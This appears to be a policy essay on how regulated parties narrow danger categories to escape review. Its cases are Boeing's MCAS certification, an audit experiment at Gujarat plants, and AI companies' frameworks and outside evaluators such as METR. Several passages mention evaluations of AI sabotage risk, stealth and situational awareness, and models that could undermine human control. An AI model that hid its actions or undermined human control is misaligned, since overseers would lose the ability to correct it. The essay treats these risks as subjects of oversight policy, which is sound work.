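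The description was technically correct, and the FAA treated MCAS as part of the speed trim system in 2020. But MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the older function did, and it did so to change how heavy the controls felt to the pilot, whereas the stabilizer normally keeps the aircraft balanced. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that Boeing should have presented MCAS as a new function. If FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

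The link with speed trim also affected the design. Boeing had considered a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, which would have revealed the system's existence to pilots, but dropped it because the existing speed trim warning would cover such a failure.

### A hazard rating based on four seconds

Engineers rate a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in a steep test maneuver, so it did not consider a second sensor necessary.

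Boeing based these ratings on the assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, one Boeing test pilot did so with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, since not every pilot would react quickly enough, but Boeing kept the lower one. It mentioned the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing found no record of having sent any of them to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

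Two pilots are too few to show how often others would fail, and they were flying a tight turn that airline passengers rarely experience. But the result was a good reason to run more tests under realistic conditions. Boeing's simulations never included the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off in the cockpit. Its rating therefore depended on a reaction time that Boeing had not tested with those alarms going off.

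### More power, and no mention in the manual

MCAS was originally designed to operate only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots seldom meet, and to move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30 the program's leaders approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

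A few hours later, Forkner asked the FAA group that sets pilot training for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew that day. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had approved the redesign, but he later told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

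Boeing says it told the FAA many times about the expansion of MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version in test flights. This can be true even if the group that sets training was not told, since that group works separately from the engineers who certify the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described the information on MCAS as fragmented and found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to include the low-speed function.

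The FAA also gave up its best chance to notice. It had kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, just after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. It certified the MAX that March.

### What the documents show about motive

The 2013 documents show that employees wanted to avoid extra certification work, training and cost, but not that anyone at the meeting thought MCAS was dangerous and wanted to hide it. The version they discussed was also much weaker than the final one. One critic, the software expert and pilot Greg Travis, told the committee's staff that describing MCAS as part of speed trim was meant to "give shade and cover" to the idea that it was not new. That inference fits the email well. It is harder to establish whether Boeing later kept MCAS out of the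 manuals to deceive anyone, and the committee itself says this is difficult to know.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had expressly called it "new". It also points out that the 2013 discussion ended with a decision to keep the name. This defense answers the charge of concealment better than the charge that Boeing played the software down. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS early on as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely. Republicans on the committee called the committee's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the inspector general and the international panel reached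 similar conclusions on this point.

Boeing changed how it described the software, and the software no longer seemed to meet the definition of a new system, though the definition itself had not changed. After the first crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". A company can describe almost any software as an addition to something older, much as Google answered questions about Deep Think by saying it ran on an existing model. Whether a rule for new systems applies therefore depends heavily on who describes the software.

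### The crashes and the criminal case

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not keep the nose up. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing made MCAS less powerful and connected it to both sensors, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

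By that month, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Suppose a simulator requirement would have cost it $1 billion across all its customers, and the training or the closer review would have prevented the crashes. Accepting the requirement would then have made financial sense if the chance of such a loss was above about 5 percent. Boeing thus bore enough of the harm to have a strong financial reason for caution. Its staff apparently thought the chance was far lower, and their description of MCAS made outsiders less likely to correct them.

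The criminal case was narrower than the dispute about MCAS, and the charge did not depend on the 2013 plan. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in exchange for a deferred prosecution. Of that, $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families and heirs, according to the legal publisher PubKGroup. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing blamed two low-level employees. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion.

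In May 2024 the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company* recorded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but a judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Two Democratic senators had warned that letting the company and its executives avoid accountability "would be a serious mistake", according to OPB (2025). The judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

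### The 2020 reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls or change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. They must also disclose failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. The duty depends on what a system does, so Boeing could not have avoided it by calling MCAS an addition to speed trim.

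The act also limits delegation. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave, which would have included the four-second assumption. The FAA must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with those employees' work face fines.

The manufacturer proposes whether a change to an aircraft is significant, but the FAA still decides. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the changed product rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects. Congress later told the FAA to revise the rule so that engineers consider the whole aircraft.

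Congress soon relaxed one of the new requirements because of cost and delay. The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern warning system after December 2022, but Boeing had two more versions of the MAX awaiting approval. Congress exempted them just as the deadline arrived and, in return, required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The exemption preserved the omission that Boeing had negotiated ten years earlier, although a common cockpit does have safety benefits for pilots who fly several versions.

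Later reviews suggest that the rules on independence have only partly worked. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing's reorganization of its authorized representatives had reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Independent pay would address this weakness. In October 2024, the inspector general reported that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was not effective. Neither review tested whether the disclosure rules would catch another system like MCAS.

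## Measures that keep a category from shrinking, and what they cost

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress widened what manufacturers must disclose and gave the FAA more control over the employees who check designs on its behalf. The first change concerns the wording of the rule that triggers disclosure, and the second concerns the independence of the people who apply it. In the declaration model, a developer declares a system dangerous only if it thinks the chance of danger, p, is greater than the cost of declaring, C, divided by the loss it would suffer from staying silent if the danger is real, including any expected fine. The model suggests further remedies: having someone else estimate p, raising the expected fine, lowering C, or deciding in advance how to treat doubt about p. The best evidence concerns having someone else estimate p.

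### Auditors the plant does not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The penalties are severe on paper, since the regulator can bar an auditor for filing false reports and can close a plant or cut off its electricity. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

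*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They left 240 randomly chosen plants under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

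The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audits under the old system falsely reported a reading within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an implausibly clean result.

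Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

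The experiment changed all parts of the package at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, and without re-checks a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. The package cost about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420) more per audit than plants had been paying, plus the cost of the re-checks.

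The new audit system did not get more plants to submit audits. About 30 percent of the plants under it filed nothing in either year, about the same share as before the experiment. Some had closed or changed products, but plants that don't file usually claim that the requirement does not apply to them. Certain dye makers, for instance, are exempt if they discharge less than 25,000 liters of wastewater a day. Independent auditors reported more honestly, but they could do nothing about a plant that had wrongly classified itself as exempt.

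Pollution readings are also easier to verify than most judgments about danger, because a second team can use the same instruments at the same outlet. But the conflict of interest also arises outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Despite repeated calls for reform, the researchers knew of no enacted law anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

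### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators much deeper access, but they still choose the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says the company has started to give a team from METR access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

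In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which could narrow oversight in another way. For example, an assessor whose scope covers monitoring may never see how staff decided that a model fell short of Critical.

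METR had tried deep access at Anthropic before the October announcement. From August 12 to October 29, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study used about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

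| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | METR's 2026 study at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool | No payment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Who could check the evaluator's work | The regulator, which rarely did | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Outsiders, without most of the key evidence |
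| What could follow from a bad result | Penalties from the regulator | Penalties from the regulator | Publication, with redactions |

Taking no payment frees METR from one of the main faults of the Gujarat system, but it can still lose its access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

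SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which at least give METR a right to publish. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's July models had crossed the threshold for automated research, which is evidence against capture so far. But SE Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Anthropic's chief executive has compared such evaluators to bank examiners, but METR can only publish a different answer, not act on it as an examiner could.

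An independent evaluator also cannot make up for poor measurement. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimate alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on reasonable choices in the analysis. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so even an honest evaluator with extensive access could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed it.

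*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several protections similar to those in Gujarat: standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also proposes a nonprofit body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. This body would do some of the checking that the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and without it a careless or friendly auditor would be hard to detect.

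### Checking decisions that no review is needed

Reviewers mostly see cases already classified as dangerous. Narrowing the category moves cases out of their view, so someone has to re-examine a sample of the excluded cases. The sample size needed depends on how common mistakes are. If 5 percent of exclusions are wrong, an inspector who re-checks 20 at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, and needs to check 59 for a 95 percent chance. Sampling therefore suits regulators with many cases, such as the board that may audit pathogen researchers' statements that no review is needed. A leading AI company releases only a few important models a year, so an evaluator could examine every decision that a model fell below a threshold.

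METR's reviews of Anthropic come close to that. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR read the unredacted drafts and asked for more nonpublic evidence, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review changed over several rounds. METR (2026) later found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report.

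The August report is the clearest example of what such a check can find. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it left out the doubt, which mattered a great deal so close to the threshold. METR thought that calling the factor roughly two would have told readers more. Readers learned how close the estimate was to two only because an outsider had read both versions.

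In the declaration model, a re-check raises q, the chance of a fine, but this has little effect if the fine is small. In the earlier example, declaring costs $50 million and the private loss is $200 million if the danger turns out to be real, so the cut-off is 25 percent. If an inspector re-checks one case in five and always finds the danger, lowering the cut-off to 5 percent requires a fine of $4 billion. If the inspector re-checks every case, $800 million is enough. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A re-check can protect people without a large fine if the inspector can order safeguards, which METR cannot do.

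Re-checks work better if the company keeps a dated record of every exclusion. A useful entry would give the model version, the wording of the rule on that day, the test results, the reasons for the exclusion and the name of whoever decided. An investigator could then tell whether staff settled on an interpretation before or after they saw the results. Dates can also show what public announcements leave out. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts in METR's study was the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, because an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor.

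Such a record takes little time to keep, but it can become evidence against the company, as Boeing's dated emails and database entries did. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore tell its staff to write less or to have lawyers draft the entries. A regulator could reduce this problem by making the record compulsory and penalizing a missing entry more heavily than an honest mistake.

### Wording that leaves less room

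If "cannot rule out" is the trigger, as it was in OpenAI's first finding about Astra, doubt alone is enough to require safeguards, so harmless models can trigger them too. Suppose a company tests 20 models, only one is dangerous, and the tests can clear 12 of the 19 harmless ones. The company must then apply safeguards to the other eight at $50 million each, and $350 million of that goes to seven harmless models. The spending is worthwhile if the dangerous model could cause $10 billion of harm, but not if it could cause only $100 million.

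The wording still leaves the company to judge what evidence is enough to rule something out. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold while conceding that it could hardly be confident in that conclusion. A rule that specified the evidence required, such as a minimum level of elicitation and an outside tester's agreement, would leave the company less discretion.

A company could also promise not to loosen its definitions between a test and a release. The definitions in force when testing began would apply to that model, and any looser wording would take effect with the next one. This would have prevented Anthropic from easing its security standard days before activating it in May 2025, and OpenAI from applying a new reading of its framework to GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher points out that current laws do not stop companies from weakening a commitment. Google expressly allows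 a similar change to its alert thresholds, or warning scores. If a model reaches one but staff judge that it is still far from the dangerous level, their response may include "updating the alert threshold".

Google's flexibility has a reasonable purpose, because a warning score may turn out to be too low and keeping it would waste effort on harmless models. A freeze would also lock in rules that are mistakenly too weak, unless it applied only to loosening. But a company with a good case for a looser rule can usually wait one release, or ask someone outside to approve an exception. The delay could be expensive, and a company could avoid the freeze by loosening its rule before testing began.

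Under an American merger regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, the authorities disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid notification, and apply the rules to the substance of the deal. In one of the regulation's examples, two companies want to form a joint venture. One sets up an almost empty company and sells half of it to the other for a trivial sum, and then both put in the real money. Each step looks exempt, but the companies must still notify the authorities. A similar rule for AI could treat two training runs as one if a developer had split the work to stay below a computing limit.

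The regulation has not stopped avoidance. Mergers still clustered just below the reporting threshold between 2001 and 2019, while it was in force. To enforce it, the authorities have to learn about a deal that nobody reported, then show why the companies arranged it as they did. Motive is hard to show because a payment that depends on later results can have an ordinary business purpose and also help keep the stated price below the threshold. Honest companies can't be sure that a sensible arrangement won't look like avoidance later. The authorities don't have to show motive if a duty depends on what a system does, as in the 2020 aircraft certification reform.

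### A smaller step before the large one

Adding an intermediate tier reduces the jump in requirements at a threshold. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels below its existing critical levels. A critical level concerns "severe" harm and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A tracked level concerns "significant" harm and requires a lighter assessment and proportionate safeguards. Google has set one tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its circumstances and hide what it does.

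The second of these fills a gap in Google's previous framework, which had no criteria for accepting the risk that a model undermines human control. The new version's criteria cover high-risk use inside the company as well as public release. A model reaches the level if its abilities mean that human control "cannot be ruled out as being significantly undermined". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published by staff of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but calls this definition vague, since Google does not say which tests would determine whether a model meets it. The commentary also finds that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain.

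Extra steps can also weaken protection. Suppose full safeguards cost $50 million and prevent all the harm, and Google or another developer adds a lighter set that costs $5 million and prevents 40 percent of it. If the danger is real and nothing prevents the harm, the developer again loses $200 million of its own, and the fine is too small to matter.

| Developer's estimate of the chance of danger | With one large step | With a smaller step added |
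|---|---|---|
| Below 6.25% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 6.25% to 25% | No safeguards | Lighter safeguards |
| 25% to 37.5% | Full safeguards | Lighter safeguards |
| Above 37.5% | Full safeguards | Full safeguards |

The lighter safeguards protect people from many systems that would otherwise have had no safeguards. But they also give the developer a cheaper alternative to full safeguards. For a system with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, moving from the lighter safeguards to the full ones costs another $45 million and saves the developer only $36 million in expected losses. The vague line between "significant" and "severe" makes it easier to stop at the lighter ones. Google could reduce the temptation by defining the upper level precisely or by letting an outsider decide when a model has reached it.

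In the same revision that added a new category, Google made its rule for re-testing models stricter in one way and looser in another. Staff must now compare an update with the last version that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements can no longer escape notice just because each is small. But a material improvement no longer triggers a new assessment by itself. Google must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, which the previous version gave only as the explanation for the rule.

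### Making it cheaper to declare

A company will declare more often if declaring costs less. Faster review is the easiest way to lower that cost because it need not weaken any safeguard. If quicker decisions cut the cost of declaring from $50 million to $30 million, the cut-off in the example falls from 25 to 15 percent. But more reviewers cost money, and a reviewer under pressure to finish may approve things too readily, as the FAA's delegation of work to Boeing suggests.

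Making the automatic consequences milder is more controversial. Karnofsky argues that the threat of a long pause pushed Anthropic's staff towards finding that no pause was due. The obvious objection is that the category existed to trigger that consequence. If meeting it requires only a report and some research, the category does not protect anyone from a dangerous model, and a company can declare it met and carry on as before.

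Supporters of milder safeguards reply that a strict safeguard protects nobody while companies avoid triggering it. The strength of this reply depends on how many systems companies would otherwise keep out of the category. Suppose the milder safeguards cost $10 million and prevent half the harm, and the developer's cut-off for declaring a system falls from a 25 percent chance of harm to 10 percent. Suppose also that two systems each have a 40 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and ten others each have a 15 percent chance of causing the same amount. Under the strict rule, the developer declares only the first two, which prevents $8 billion of expected harm. Under the mild rule, it declares all twelve, which prevents $11.5 billion. If there were four of the less risky systems instead of ten, the mild rule would prevent $7 billion, less than the strict rule's $8 billion.

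Nobody has good figures for how many systems lie between the two cut-offs. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 is consistent with the argument for milder consequences, but the threat of investor lawsuits may also explain it. A compromise would keep the automatic consequences mild and let a regulator impose heavier ones after reading the company's report. That would bring back some of the fear of declaring, because companies would expect the heavier consequences. It might still work if a company that reported early could count on better treatment than one that waited for an inspector.

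### Standards written by someone else

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Gallagher wants a similar arrangement for AI because an audit is worth little if the company can write a standard that is easy to pass. She cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government decides what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies compete to develop the technical methods.

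Under an outside standard, the party that pays for the review no longer defines the category. The standard also reduces the competitive part of C, since rivals under the same standard face similar delays. But letting companies choose among private standard-setters could undo much of this, because they would have the same reason to prefer a lenient one as Gujarat's plants had to prefer a lenient auditor. The government would have to assign standard-setters to companies or police the standards closely.

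Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor can verify or refute. Cotra thinks researchers first need to see the evidence and argue about it, which they cannot do if they have to rely on someone's private judgment.

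Cotra's argument counts against Anthropic's redactions in particular. METR said the redactions left readers depending on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Both claims can be true, but if Cotra is right, secrecy also delays the standards that would reduce the need for outside judgment.

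The difficulty varies by danger. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum for automated AI research based on the observed rate of progress, and find that it would already cover the wording of the three main companies. For hacking, they derive limits from expected harm, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. That figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose many of the model's other numbers for illustration. A standard-setter could reasonably start with AI research, publish a provisional limit for hacking, and wait for better evidence on biological weapons. Companies could still set stricter limits.

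An outside body can stop a company from rewriting a definition, but the company will still look for arrangements that fall just outside it. Banks, for example, restructured their conduits to get around the accounting rules written after Enron. The body therefore has to revise its standards as companies adapt, which takes money, staff and some protection from the industry's lobbying.

### The case against broad categories

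Most of these measures bring more cases to reviewers, and careful review takes a lot of work. METR's study of one question at one company took about 27 person-weeks. If twelve companies each needed a study like that for each of three dangers, twice a year, the work would occupy about 44 specialists full time. The industry could afford that, but *Frontier AI Auditing* treats expanding the supply of qualified auditors without lowering quality as one of the main obstacles. A definition that covered ten times as many models would require about 440 specialists. If only 44 were available, each model would get a tenth of the attention, and the dangerous ones might be harder to find than under a narrower definition.

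Reviewers also need enough expertise to use their access well. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Sending more models to reviewers who have neither would add delay but little knowledge.

Delaying useful work can also do harm. The research suspensions of 2025 stopped studies of tuberculosis along with more dangerous experiments. A required review may also delay an AI company's fix for a security flaw. A fair comparison has to include these losses, which are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have recovered or the attacks that would have failed.

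Broad rules can also lose political support, as stricter supervision of midsize banks did before Congress cut it back in 2018. A somewhat narrower rule that lasts may protect people better than a broad one that legislators abandon after a few years. Any industry can abuse this argument by threatening to campaign for repeal. The argument should carry more weight where reviewers have examined many cases and found little danger.

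In Gujarat, the regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. It considered the old audits too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry, including plants that had been paying for inaccurate audits, then asked the state's High Court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator was not following up on the reports. The court rejected the request.
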